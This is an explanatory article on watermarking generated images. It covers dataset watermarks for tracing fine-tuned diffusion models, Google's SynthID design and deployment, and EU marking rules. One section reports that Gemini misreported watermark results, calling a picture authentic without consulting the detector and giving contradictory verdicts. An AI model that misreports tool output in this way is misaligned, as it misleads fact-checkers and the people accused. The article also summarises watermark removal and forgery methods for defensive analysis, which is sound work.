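Glaze is designed to stop every model from learning an artist's style, including models the artist has licensed. An owner who would allow research but not commercial use may prefer to let models learn from the pictures and look for evidence of it afterwards. The owner can do this with a dataset watermark, a faint mark added to a set of pictures before publication. A model fine-tuned on the pictures should learn the mark along with their subject or style. The owner can then look for the mark in the model's output, without access to the weights.

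Fine-tuned models rarely reproduce ordinary watermarks from their training images. Li, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable Verification of Unauthorized Data Usage in Personalized Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, put two existing payload watermarks on photographs of a dog and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on them. The model learned to draw the dog well within the first 100 to 200 steps, but even after 500 steps the watermark reader got only about half the bits right, no better than guessing. Li and colleagues suspect that because a pretrained model can already generate dogs, it learns only what distinguishes this one during fine-tuning, and the watermark is irrelevant to that.

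### DIAGNOSIS: a slight warp

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *DIAGNOSIS*, replace the payload with a geometric change:

1. The owner warps the pictures slightly with a fixed function.
2. The owner trains a classifier to tell warped pictures from unwarped ones, and holds back a tenth of the pictures to measure its errors.
3. When a suspicious model appears, the owner generates 50 images with it and finds the share α that the classifier calls warped.
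4. A t-test decides whether α is too high to be chance.

For N images, the owner claims misuse if

√(N − 1) × (α − β − τ) > t × √(α(1 − α))

Here β is the classifier's false alarm rate on held-out unwarped images, and τ is a safety margin of 5 percentage points. The critical value t for a 5 percent significance level is about 1.68 for 50 images. If β is zero, α must exceed 13.1 percent, so seven warped images out of 50 are enough.

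The classifier found the warp in 91.2 percent of images from models fine-tuned on marked pictures and in 5.1 percent of images from other models. The test judged every model correctly in nine settings, each with 20 models of either kind. But if each image from an unrelated model has a 5.1 percent chance of a false alarm, at least seven out of 50 images will be flagged about 1.3 percent of the time. An artist who checked 1,000 unrelated models on a sharing site would therefore get false positives for about 13 of them.

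The signal weakens quickly when the trainer mixes in other pictures. The warp appeared in 96 percent of outputs when all the training pictures had it, 38 percent when half did, and 14 percent when a fifth did, which barely passes the test. A second version of DIAGNOSIS adds the nonsense word "tq" to the captions of marked pictures. With this trigger, marking 2 percent of the pictures put the warp in 92 percent of outputs. However, a trainer can replace the captions. When Li and colleagues did so with a captioning program, the share of outputs with the warp fell from 92–100 percent to 4–15 percent.

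### SIREN: a mark that helps the model learn

Li and colleagues' own method, SIREN, makes the mark relevant to what the model is learning. If L(x, c) is the model's denoising error on picture x with prompt c, SIREN trains a network G to produce a mark G(x) that minimises

L(x + G(x), c) − L(x, c)

averaged over the pictures. AdvDM raises the same error to disrupt learning. SIREN lowers it, so a marked picture of a dog fits the word "dog" slightly better than the original does. The owner doesn't know which model or captions the trainer will use, so SIREN substitutes its own copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and generic prompts. It also limits visible colour changes and trains an extractor that gives marked pictures low scores.

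To test a model, the owner compares the scores of 30 of its images with those of 30 images from a model fine-tuned on the unmarked originals. If F(s) and H(s) are the shares of each set that score below s, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test looks for the largest gap between them:

max |F(s) − H(s)| > K × √(1/30 + 1/30)

At a significance level of one in a billion, K is about 3.27 and the gap must exceed 0.84, so the two sets of scores can hardly overlap. SIREN detected nearly all misuse at that level on four image datasets. It also worked on two commercial fine-tuning services whose settings were hidden.

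The one-in-a-billion figure is the chance of such a gap if both models' scores follow the same distribution. A model trained on different, unmarked pictures may score differently for reasons unrelated to the mark, so the actual false positive rate can be higher. When Li and colleagues replaced their extractor with a conventional two-class classifier, the false positive rate was 100 percent at this nominal level. They designed SIREN's extractor to generalise better to unfamiliar unmarked pictures.

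### A benchmark and its missing baseline

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Dataset Watermarking for Fine-tuning Traceability of Customized Diffusion Models*, compared four marks under a common threat model. The owner marks the pictures without knowing how anyone will use them. The user chooses the fine-tuning method, may mix in unmarked pictures, and may process the pictures first to remove the mark. The benchmark therefore measures three things:

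- Universality is whether the mark works across fine-tuning methods and kinds of picture.
- Transmissibility is whether it still passes into the output when only some of the training pictures carry it.
- Robustness is whether it survives processing before training.

The tests fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on pictures of faces, Pokémon and paintings, using four methods. Each method was tested with and without training the text encoder, the part that interprets the prompt. According to the supplement to *Evaluating Dataset Watermarking*, each run used only 10 training pictures. The table gives detection accuracy for faces. DeAttack, the benchmark's own watermark removal method, blurs or otherwise degrades the training pictures and then restores them with a neural network.

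| Mark | Eight fine-tuning settings | After three versions of DeAttack (LoRA only) |
|---|---|---|
| DiffusionShield | 99–100% | 98–100% |
| WatermarkDM | Mostly 91–98% | 48–56% |
| DIAGNOSIS | 20–92% | 68–78% |
| SIREN | 54–56% | 52% |

DiffusionShield also remained readable when only two out of ten pictures carried it. Ordinary blur, compression and noise did little harm to DiffusionShield or WatermarkDM. Wang and colleagues conclude that DeAttack can remove dataset watermarks completely, but the table supports this only for WatermarkDM. SIREN was already near chance before the attack, DIAGNOSIS scored higher with the attack than without it (40 percent) in the same setting, and DiffusionShield hardly changed. In a further test on SDXL, DeAttack lowered accuracy from 70–98 percent to 49–59 percent, but the supplement does not identify the watermark used.

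The percentages are also hard to compare. The DIAGNOSIS figure appears to be the share of images with the warp, and 20 percent, or 10 images out of 50, would be enough to pass its original test. For a payload, the figure is the share of bits recovered correctly, so 50 percent is no better than guessing.

DiffusionShield's results are suspiciously good. Its accuracy was nearly 99 percent even with textual inversion, which leaves the image generator unchanged and only learns a new word for the prompt. One word seems unlikely to carry a faint pixel pattern so precisely. A watermark decoder that tended to return the payload for any picture would give similar results. The benchmark lists the accuracy for unmarked models as "N/A", so its results don't rule this out.

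A second benchmark, *DWBench* (Ren, Yu and colleagues, 2026), ranked the marks in the opposite order. It tested 25 methods, 15 of them on image generators, and also fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on Pokémon pictures. DiffusionShield's reader got only 50.1 percent of bits right, even when every training picture carried the mark. SIREN's mark was detectable in at least 98 percent of outputs when a tenth or more of the training pictures carried it, at a false positive rate of 5 percent. Differences in training length, mark strength or the number of pictures might explain the reversal. Until someone explains it, an owner cannot rely on either ranking.

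All five payload marks in *DWBench* did badly, with at most 62 percent of bits correct. *HMARK* (2025) proposes a newer payload mark for fine-tuning, intended for owners who can only send prompts to the suspect model.

### When generated images become training data

Companies also train models on images from other companies' generators. If the generator watermarks its output, its owner may hope to find the watermark in the new model's images. Researchers call a watermark that carries over through training "radioactive".

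In the first results for diffusion models, *Are Watermarks for Diffusion Models Radioactive?* (Dubiński, Meintz and colleagues, 2025) found that no watermark it tested passed into a second model fine-tuned on the first model's images. A fuller study, *Radioactive Watermarks in Diffusion and Autoregressive Image Generative Models* (Meintz, Dubiński and colleagues, 2025), tested Tree-Ring, Stable Signature and the pseudorandom-code watermark. The detectors found each mark in all of the first model's images but in only 1 percent of the second model's, the same as the false positive rate. Training for 800 passes on a single marked image did not transfer the mark either.

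Meintz and colleagues give two reasons why the fine-tuned model did not keep the watermarks. Stable Diffusion's autoencoder erased one mark, a payload embedded in the pixels of the training images, before the denoiser could learn it. The other three survived encoding but disappeared during training on noised latents. Tree-Ring and the pseudorandom code also face a simpler obstacle, because the fine-tuned model starts from its own noise, which contains no rings or codeword. It would have to learn to generate images that happen to invert to the provider's pattern.

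Models that work directly on pixels kept more of the watermarks. The payload mark was detectable in 82.5 percent of the first model's images and 82.2 percent of the second's, and Tree-Ring passed from Stable Diffusion into 80 percent of a pixel model's images. These models' images were only 32 pixels a side, so the result has little commercial relevance. Autoregressive models, which build a picture piece by piece from a fixed vocabulary, can also pass on marks. Meintz and colleagues designed a mark that carried over to 29 to 38 percent of a second model's images, and *BitMark for Infinity* (2025) reports strong transfer for another mark.

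Latent diffusion models can retain a newer watermark from their fine-tuning images, although earlier marks did not survive. *SERUM* (2026) fine-tuned two models on marked images from Stable Diffusion 2.1 and measured detection at a false positive rate of 1 percent. The detector found the mark in 52 percent of images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 after LoRA fine-tuning and in 77 percent after full fine-tuning. It found the mark in 97 percent of images from SANA, a different kind of model. The earlier failures were therefore due to the particular marks used.

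As companies collect new training data from the web, generated images may go through many rounds of training and generation. *Watermark Degradation Across Model Iterations* (June 2026), a study from CISPA, a German research centre for information security, followed watermarks through such rounds. It reports that one mark stayed highly detectable in later generations even when marked images made up only 1 percent of the training data. Others decayed severely and had a finite lifetime.

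The CISPA study combines weak evidence from many images, which can reveal a mark that single-image tests miss. Suppose a detector flags 1 percent of unmarked images and 2 percent of a suspect model's images. One flagged image means little, but in a set of 10,000 unmarked images the expected number of false alarms is 100, with a standard deviation of about 10. Finding 200 flagged images among 10,000 from the suspect model would be ten standard deviations above that. The calculation needs an accurate baseline, because a detector that happens to flag 2 percent of an innocent model's images would give the same result.

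### What a finding proves

A positive result is good evidence that a model was trained on an owner's pictures only if models that weren't trained on them rarely produce one. Ren and colleagues tested this by training on pictures from five owners who used the same marking method, each with a different trigger word. They then ran the test for a sixth owner, whose pictures were not in the training data. The test's nominal false positive rate was 5 percent.

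| Method | Detected for owners whose pictures were used | Detected for the sixth owner |
|---|---|---|
| DIAGNOSIS with trigger | 98.5% | 14.7% |
| AdvWM | 90.4% | 43.3% |
| GaussWM | 66.3% | 32.7% |
| EnTruth | 59.6% | 54.7% |
| DwtWM | 41.7% | 44.7% |

These methods teach the model nearly the same mark for every owner, and the model evidently reproduces it for unfamiliar trigger words too. With EnTruth or DwtWM, the sixth owner would have had about as strong a case as the real victims. When each owner used a different method, the sixth owner's rate was at most 11 percent. Many artists would probably use the same free tool, so false accusations could become more common if marking becomes popular.

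Testing a suspect model with decoy keys or triggers alongside the real one would make the evidence stronger. *Watermarking for Proprietary Dataset Protection* (2026), a study of language models, presents a test whose p-values stay valid even if a particular base model interacts with a particular key. An image owner could pursue the same goal by choosing a key or trigger at random from 1,000 candidates, depositing the choice with a third party before publication, and later testing the suspect model with all 1,000. If the model never learned from the marked pictures, the real key has a one in 1,000 chance of scoring highest, even if the model responds more strongly to some keys than others or other people have used the same watermarking tool.

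A mark identifies whoever marked the pictures, who may not be their author. A distributor could mark a public collection and later claim it. Pictures may also carry several marks, which interfere with one another. In Ren and colleagues' tests with two marks, SIREN's detection rate ranged from 35 to 100 percent depending on the other mark. DwtWM's detection rate was 100 percent whenever EnTruth was also present, and Ren and colleagues suspect that EnTruth contains a similar pattern. If so, an owner who used DwtWM might falsely detect it in a model trained only on somebody else's pictures marked with EnTruth.

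Even if a model tests positive for the watermark, the accused trainer may never have downloaded the owner's pictures. The mark could have come from a base model that someone else trained on them, or from generated images that inherited it. A positive result also cannot show whether the trainer had a licence. Settling these points would require dated originals and records of where the training data came from.

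A negative result proves much less than a positive one. In *DWBench*, none of the ten methods without a payload passed the dataset-level check when 2 percent of the training pictures carried a mark. An artist with 20 marked pictures in a collection of 1,000 would be in this position. New captions or cleaning could also have removed the mark. For Tree-Ring in a latent diffusion model, the detector gives about the same result whether or not the trainer used the marked images, so a negative result is no evidence either way.

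Dataset watermarks cannot help with pictures already online without them. *RECOVER*, presented at a machine-learning conference in 2026, proposes a test for unauthorised fine-tuning that requires no change to the pictures.

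## SynthID, a watermark in mass use

Google marks every picture its own generators make, using a system called SynthID that it announced in August 2023. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, designed the version for images and what it learned from running it. By October 2025, SynthID had marked more than ten billion images and video frames.

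### Why Google chose a post-hoc mark

SynthID adds its mark to the finished picture. One neural network embeds a faint pattern and another detects it, as in HiDDeN. Gowal and colleagues give mostly practical reasons why Google didn't build the mark into its generators instead.

Google runs many generators and keeps replacing them. An in-generation mark is tied to a particular model, so every new model could need its own detector, and anyone checking a picture would have to run them all. A post-hoc mark needs only one detector, and the payload can record which model made the picture. Engineers can also repair the watermark or switch it off without changing the generator. Other companies can use it because it doesn't depend on how their models work.

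Slow detection was a particular drawback of starting-noise marks such as Tree-Ring and Gaussian Shading, which need an inversion for every check. Gowal and colleagues expect detectors to run orders of magnitude more often than embedders, because social networks, search engines and companies that collect training data will want to scan most of what they handle. The embedder must also be fast because a user is waiting for the picture, and SynthID's designers aim to add less than 10% to the generation time.

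A drawback of SynthID is that it changes every picture, whereas Gaussian Shading provably preserves the quality of a single image. Gowal and colleagues answer that they can at least measure the damage by comparing each picture with and without its mark. A loss of variety, which Gunn and colleagues found in Gaussian Shading, is much harder to test for. Anyone who runs a model can skip adding a post-hoc mark, which is the usual objection to such marks, but this matters little when the generator runs only on the company's own servers.

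The two networks learn together. If f is the embedder, g the detector and τ a random edit such as cropping or compression, training looks for

minimise E[ ℓ(g(τ(f(x))), +1) + ℓ(g(τ(x)), −1) ] subject to d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε

Here ℓ is the penalty for a wrong verdict, E averages over pictures and edits, and d measures the visible difference between a picture x and its marked version. The first term penalises missed marks after an edit, and the second penalises false alarms on edited pictures without a mark. A larger ε allows a stronger mark. The formula draws marked and unmarked pictures from the same population. This differs from how the detector will be used in practice, but it keeps the system from depending on how pictures from today's generators look.

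### Detection without a known payload

Stable Signature's detector counts how many bits match a payload, so it needs a specific payload to check against. This is awkward when many generators and partner companies use the same watermark, because a suspect picture could carry any of their payloads. SynthID's detector therefore produces one score for whether a mark is present and a separate reading for each bit. A site that only needs to label AI-generated pictures can use the score alone.

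Gowal and colleagues published results for SynthID-O, a version that Google offers to partners. It stores 136 bits in a 512 by 512 pixel picture. The separate score also detected marks better than counting matching bits did. On pictures edited at the harshest settings, it found 99.7 percent of marks, compared with 98.9 percent for bit counting. For combinations of harsh edits, the figures were 98 and 92 percent.

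Recovering the whole payload is harder than detecting the watermark. After edits of random strength, SynthID-O read 99.6 percent of bits correctly. If errors were independent, all 136 bits would be correct in about 57 percent of pictures (0.9959^136 ≈ 0.57). Errors probably cluster in a few badly damaged pictures, so the real share should be higher. The tests used no error correction, which a provider can add by using part of the payload for redundancy.

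### What people could see

Gowal and colleagues found image quality the hardest requirement to measure. During development, team members zoomed in on original and marked pictures side by side and tried to pick the marked one. They aimed for a watermark that they would identify correctly only 40 to 60 percent of the time. The test was demanding because they knew what earlier marks looked like and deliberately chose difficult pictures. A faint pattern is harder to hide in logos, smooth gradients, pixel art and black-and-white photographs, which are rare in the photo collections researchers normally use.

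For the published comparison, outside raters saw one version of a picture at a time and looked for flaws. Each scheme received 5,000 ratings of marked pictures and 5,000 of unmarked ones, based on 1,000 pictures from Google's Imagen generator. To check the raters, the researchers added ten pictures with obvious flaws and discarded the ratings of anyone who identified fewer than 70 percent of these pictures. SynthID-O caused the smallest increase in reported flaws, followed by Video Seal 1.0, and StegaStamp caused the largest.

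An earlier version of Video Seal and one version of TrustMark scored well on automatic quality measures, but people rated them poorly, apparently because such measures don't reflect flaws that are small but obvious.

Google treats a mark as invisible if raters don't report significantly more flaws in marked pictures than in unmarked ones. With 5,000 ratings for each group, the standard error of the difference can be as large as one percentage point, so a mark that spoiled one picture in a hundred, or 100 million out of ten billion, could pass.

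### Thirty kinds of edit

The robustness tests used 10,000 photographs and 30 edits that anyone can make on a phone or that software makes automatically, including rotation, flipping, cropping, compression, colour filters and added text. The tests applied each edit once at a random strength and once at its most severe setting. They used a single threshold for all edits, set so that the false positive rate averaged one in a thousand at the severe settings. Earlier studies often chose a new threshold for each edit, which makes the results look better than they would in deployment, where a detector has only one threshold.

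The table shows the share of watermarks detected. WAM, a scheme from Meta, can also watermark separate parts of an image. Where tied scores left a small range of possible shares, the table gives the midpoint.

| Edits | SynthID-O | WAM | Video Seal 1.0 | StegaStamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30, random strength | 100.0% | 90.6% | 88.8% | 72.5% |
| All 30, most severe | 99.7% | 83.4% | 76.8% | 66.7% |
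| Added noise, most severe | 100.0% | 100.0% | 97.8% | 100.0% |
| Geometric changes, most severe | 100.0% | 76.0% | 51.7% | 15.6% |
| Combined edits, most severe | 98.1% | 56.0% | 31.2% | 27.5% |

SynthID-O's lead comes mostly from its results on geometric changes and combinations of edits. Rotation and small crops defeated Tree-Ring and VINE, so the lead is a real achievement, though it partly reflects Google's training on a wide range of edits. Google also chose the edits and ran the tests itself, using the partner version rather than the one in its own products.

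A milder setting may do more damage than the most severe one. Gowal and colleagues note that neural networks can be more vulnerable to a small rotation than to a 90-degree one. The tests at random strengths include milder settings, but their results are averaged, so a weakness in a narrow range of settings could go unnoticed.

A false positive rate of one in a thousand would also be far too high for a large site. Gowal and colleagues refuse to estimate lower rates from the bit-matching formula, and 10,000 photographs are too few to measure those rates directly.

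### Planning for attackers

Gowal and colleagues classify attackers by their goals and their access. Most want to remove a mark or forge one. Some first try to copy the detector, recover a secret key or change the payload. Their access ranges from a public website to the full weights of both networks, and some also have copies of the same picture with and without the mark. These pairs are especially dangerous for a post-hoc system because subtracting one picture from the other exposes the watermark pattern.

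Google's basic defence is to train the networks on edited pictures. It can also train the detector on small changes computed to fool it. Gowal and colleagues prepare for stronger attackers than they expect, including some with full access, but they do not claim to stop a determined attacker. They aim to make attacks by outsiders too expensive to run at scale.

Gowal and colleagues try to prevent forgery by tying the watermark to the picture. During training, they add a penalty when a pattern taken from one picture would also work in another. Souček and colleagues recommended this remedy after extracting watermarks from a single image. It should also weaken averaging attacks. Gowal and colleagues don't publish forgery rates, so outsiders cannot tell how well the penalty works.

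Two requests with the same prompt and starting noise should always return the same marked picture. If the copies carried different marks, an attacker could compare them and learn something about both patterns. But marks must vary between pictures that are similar but not identical. If similar pictures all carried the same mark, an attacker could request one whose unmarked version is easy to guess, such as a plain white square, and read off the pattern. Google can also leave nearly uniform pictures unmarked, which protects the pattern but lets those pictures circulate without a label.

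Google's last line of defence is restricting access to SynthID. It can limit how many pictures someone checks per second, or give a customer the embedder without the detector. It has most control when both networks stay inside the company. A partner that uses SynthID as a service can produce pairs of marked and unmarked pictures, and publishing the networks would let everyone do so. Gowal and colleagues consider the watermark easy to remove once the networks are published, so in that case they would concentrate on preventing forgery. They also warn that attackers could use a published version to practise for attacks on the private one.

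None of this covers regeneration attacks, in which the attacker redraws the picture. Gowal and colleagues say they ensured robustness against "weak" regeneration models, such as variational autoencoders, but give no figures. They don't report robustness to regeneration with a strong diffusion model, the attack that has removed most other faint marks. The regeneration theorem applies to SynthID too. The best-known outside figure comes from Kassis, who reported that UnMarker reduced detection to about 21 percent.

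### Calibrated p-values and the right to abstain

A detector's score has to become a verdict. SynthID's designers compare it with the scores of two collections of test pictures, one marked and one unmarked. If each collection has n pictures, a suspect picture x gets two p-values:

p_0 = (1 + number of unmarked test pictures that score at least as high as x) / (n + 1)

p_1 = (1 + number of marked test pictures that score no higher than x) / (n + 1)

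A small p_0 means the score would be surprisingly high for an unmarked picture, and a small p_1 means it would be surprisingly low for a marked one. Statisticians call these conformal p-values. If the detector rules out "unmarked" only when p_0 is at most α, the false positive rate cannot exceed α. Likewise, if it rules out "marked" only when p_1 is at most α, it wrongly rejects at most a share α of marked pictures.

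This example uses 9,999 test pictures in each collection and a limit of 0.001. Each verdict below comes from comparing the p-value with that limit.

| Unmarked test pictures scoring as high | Marked test pictures scoring as low | p_0 | p_1 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,999 | 0.0005 | 0.2 | Marked |
| 4,999 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.0001 | Not marked |
| 299 | 199 | 0.03 | 0.02 | No verdict |

In the last row, the picture could plausibly belong to either collection, perhaps because someone has damaged its mark. A detector with a single threshold would have to label it one way or the other. By abstaining, SynthID can keep both kinds of error below their limits, but some pictures get no verdict. Abstaining is also sensible when an unusual picture fits neither collection and both p-values are tiny.

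Unlike the bit-matching formula for Stable Signature and the Gaussian one for Tree-Ring, this method does not assume any particular distribution of bits or scores. If the detector starts making errors, Google can also correct it by changing the test pictures instead of retraining it. But p_0 can never be smaller than 1/(n + 1), so a limit of one in a million needs at least 999,999 unmarked test pictures. Google can use that many, but few academic groups do.

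The guarantee holds only if the pictures people submit resemble the test pictures. If a new phone camera or photo app produces pictures that score higher than the unmarked collection did, false alarms will exceed α until someone updates the collection. The guarantee also doesn't cover attackers, who deliberately choose atypical pictures. When the collection includes several edited versions of the same picture, the proven limit on the error rate doubles to 2α, although Gowal and colleagues never saw the rate rise in practice.

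The same approach works for payloads. The detector tests each payload in use against the bits it has read. If several are compatible with the picture, it can return none of them, and a large number of compatible payloads suggests that someone has tampered with the picture.

### Why embedders are harder to update

Google can replace SynthID's detector overnight, and every later check will use the new one. A new embedder affects only future pictures, so billions of existing ones keep the old watermark with any weaknesses it has, and Google has to keep detecting it.

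Gowal and colleagues therefore prioritise defences that the embedder must provide, such as marks that vary with the picture. Updating the detector later cannot add these defences to pictures already in circulation. Robustness to a newly discovered edit can often wait, because a retrained detector may be able to handle it.

As new versions of the watermark accumulate, a site has to check each picture for several of them, which takes more computing time and makes false alarms more likely. Forgers can also exploit a flaw in an old version for as long as detectors accept that version.

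### A hundred billion marks, and signed records beside them

SynthID has spread quickly. Google's *Making it easier to understand how content was created and edited* reported that it had marked more than 100 billion images and videos by May 2026, along with 60,000 years of audio. In October, gen-ai.news reported a newer company figure in *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks* (2026). These totals are not strictly comparable with the 2025 figure of ten billion, which counted video frames individually.

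By May people had used Google's Gemini chatbot to look for the SynthID watermark 50 million times, or about once for every 2,000 marked images and videos. People will never check most marked pictures, so the watermark's usefulness depends heavily on whether websites check for it automatically. Google has started selling businesses a detection service for this purpose.

OpenAI adopted SynthID on 19 May 2026 for images from its own tools, and extended it to audio in July. Kakao, ElevenLabs and Nvidia also use it. Rivals would have found it much harder to adopt Google's watermark if it had been embedded in the weights or starting noise of one company's model.

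OpenAI had already been attaching signed metadata to its images since 2024. The format comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose records are called Content Credentials. A record can include which tool made a file, how someone edited it and who vouches for this information.

OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) explains why the company wanted both a signed record and a watermark. The record holds far more information, but the watermark is more likely to survive a screenshot or an upload.

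Google's Pixel 10 phone also attaches a signed record to every photograph from its built-in camera app, and Instagram is to label such pictures. A checker may therefore find several combinations:

| Signed record | Watermark | Reasonable reading |
|---|---|---|
| From an AI tool | Found | The tool made or edited the picture |
| Missing | Found | Probably AI-made or AI-edited, with the record lost on the way |
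| From a camera | Not found | A photograph, if the signature is valid |
| From a camera | Found | The two conflict, and someone has to investigate |
| Missing | Not found | No conclusion |

Many pictures online fall into the last row. OpenAI's checking tool, which looks for both signals, gives no conclusion in that case. The picture might come from a camera or from a generator that adds no watermark, or someone might have removed both signals.

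### A detector open to everyone

For more than a year, only selected testers such as journalists could use Google's standalone detector. *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* (Kohli, 2026) announced on 7 October that Google was launching it as a public platform, which accepts pictures, video and audio. *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* (Simons, 2026) reports that the detector recognises marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao, with Apple to follow.

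Until then, people had to know which company's AI might have made a picture before they could check it. Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, a help page, warns that Gemini recognises only content from Google's own AI, and OpenAI's tool recognises only OpenAI's. Someone who asked Gemini about a picture from ChatGPT could get a correct negative answer and wrongly conclude that the picture was not AI-generated. The new detector removes much of this confusion. Google has also said it can highlight which parts of a picture carry the mark, which helps when someone has pasted a generated face into a real photograph.

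Open detection also helps attackers, because they can check whether an attempt worked. DRIFT, for example, needed only about two detector answers per image. A forger can likewise test pictures and post only one that passes. Highlighted regions reveal more than a yes or no, since they could show where a mark remains.

Google requires users of its SynthID detector to sign in with a Google, Apple or OpenAI account. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* that the service bars bulk queries and deletes uploads after returning a result, but keeps a signature of each file for 24 hours. These limits make it harder to collect the thousands of verdicts needed to train a substitute detector, but they do little to stop someone who wants to remove or forge the watermark on one important picture.

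The sign-in rule also restricts honest users. Simons objects that nobody can check a file without an account at one of three large technology companies, and Google confirmed that there is no other way to check. Publishing the detector would let anyone run it privately, but it would also give attackers unlimited trials and the network's weights. Gowal and colleagues hope that longer payloads will one day allow public checking with cryptographic signatures.

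The added risk is smaller than it may seem, because attackers could already query Gemini, and OpenAI has let developers build its checks into their own software since July. The main changes in October were that one verdict now covers several companies and no longer passes through a chatbot.

### When the chatbot gets it wrong

Fact-checkers now rely on SynthID. In July 2026 Snopes exposed a fake picture of Senator Mitch McConnell in a hospital bed by finding the mark, according to eWeek's *Google SynthID Helped Expose a Viral McConnell Deepfake* (2026). In September Full Fact used the mark to trace a fake picture of the British home secretary to OpenAI's tools, as it reported in *AI image of Shabana Mahmood wearing keffiyeh headscarf circulating online* (2026). Visual inspection alone might not have settled either case.

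Some of the reported failures came from the chatbot that relayed the result. Google's *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* explains that Gemini checks for the watermark and also uses "its own reasoning" to write its reply. So a wrong answer can come from the detector, from the chatbot misreporting the detector's result, or from the chatbot replying without using the detector.

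The Intercept's *Google's AI Detection Tool Can't Decide* describes three contradictory replies from Gemini about one picture in January 2026. The White House had posted a photograph of the activist Nekima Levy Armstrong apparently crying during her arrest. A government minister had earlier posted the same scene with her face composed. Reporters gave Gemini the White House picture, a cropped and re-encoded copy of it, and the earlier version.

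Gemini answered that SynthID had found signs of Google's AI in the first two pictures and that the third seemed to be the original. The Intercept published this answer. Hours later, Gemini called the White House picture "an authentic photograph" and described the woman in it as stoic. On a third attempt, it said that, according to SynthID, the picture was not made with Google's AI.

The second reply was clearly the chatbot's error, since it did not mention SynthID and got the woman's expression wrong. The first and third replies cannot both be right. A fixed detector should give the same file the same score each time, so the chatbot is again the more likely source of the error, unless Google changed the detector that afternoon. The Intercept had not kept the exact wording of its first question, and Google said it could not reproduce the first result. Without a separate detector, nobody outside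 Google could tell whether the picture carried a mark.

A controlled test in July isolated one such fault. For *Warning*, an article on the fact-checking site Lead Stories, Schenk used pictures and videos of known origin, some made with Gemini and some with a camera. In each of four chats, he uploaded two files, one after the other, and asked about the watermark each time. Gemini always gave the second file the same verdict as the first. It said that a real photograph was AI-generated when the file before it was generated, and that a generated video had no watermark when the file before it was real.

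Colleagues reproduced the result with other files, but starting a new chat for each file avoided the problem. Google announced a fix on 16 July, and Schenk's tests appeared to confirm it. The verdict depended on the order of the files, not their content, which suggests that the fault lay in the link between the chatbot and the detector. Such a fault does not obviously explain The Intercept's case, where the answer changed when it should have stayed the same.

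Chatbots also misjudge pictures when they have no watermark tool. Full Fact (2026) found in August that several models answered its questions about fake content with misinformation, even after it had published corrections. People who want to check for a watermark are better off with a tool that does only that.

### When the detector may be wrong

In April 2026 a developer claimed to have reverse-engineered SynthID's image watermark, and Google denied it. A fair test would require altering newly watermarked images with the claimed method and reliably checking each one for the watermark. At the time, most people could check images only through Gemini. The standalone detector makes such a test easier, but the ban on bulk queries keeps the sample small.

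More troubling evidence came on 21 October, two weeks after the public launch. Full Fact (2026) reported that the detector had labelled five pictures shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, though the people who posted them denied it. Google updated the detector after the investigation. These results came directly from the detector, not through a chatbot, so Schenk's explanation does not apply.

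Some of the five cases may still not be false alarms. The label covers editing, and someone might have edited a photograph with an app without knowing that the app used AI, or received the picture from someone else who had edited it. Google's decision to update the detector suggests that at least some of the results were misleading, though an update could change either the wording of the results or the detection.

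The five pictures don't give an error rate either, because that would require knowing how many genuine photographs people had checked. At a false positive rate of one in a thousand, five false alarms would be normal among 5,000 photographs. But a low average rate does little to help a politician falsely accused of posting a fake. Simons wrote at the launch that a SynthID mark "almost guarantees" that AI generated the file. After Full Fact's report, a positive result is better treated as strong evidence that still needs a second source, such as the original camera file.

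### What European law requires

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide systems for generating images, audio, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificial. Their methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible, taking account of cost and the state of the art. The requirement does not apply to AI that only assists with standard editing or leaves the user's material substantially unchanged.

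The Act does not prescribe a technique, though its preamble mentions watermarks, metadata, cryptographic methods and fingerprints. Signed metadata alone would be hard to call robust. The reference to technical feasibility means a provider does not break the law just because a skilled attacker can erase its mark.

The marking duty took effect on 2 August 2026. An amendment that summer, known as the Digital Omnibus, gave companies until 2 December to comply for generators on the market before that date. On 5 October OpenAI extended its marking to text in the EU, citing the Act. A company that ignores the duty risks a fine of up to 15 million euros or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for small firms.
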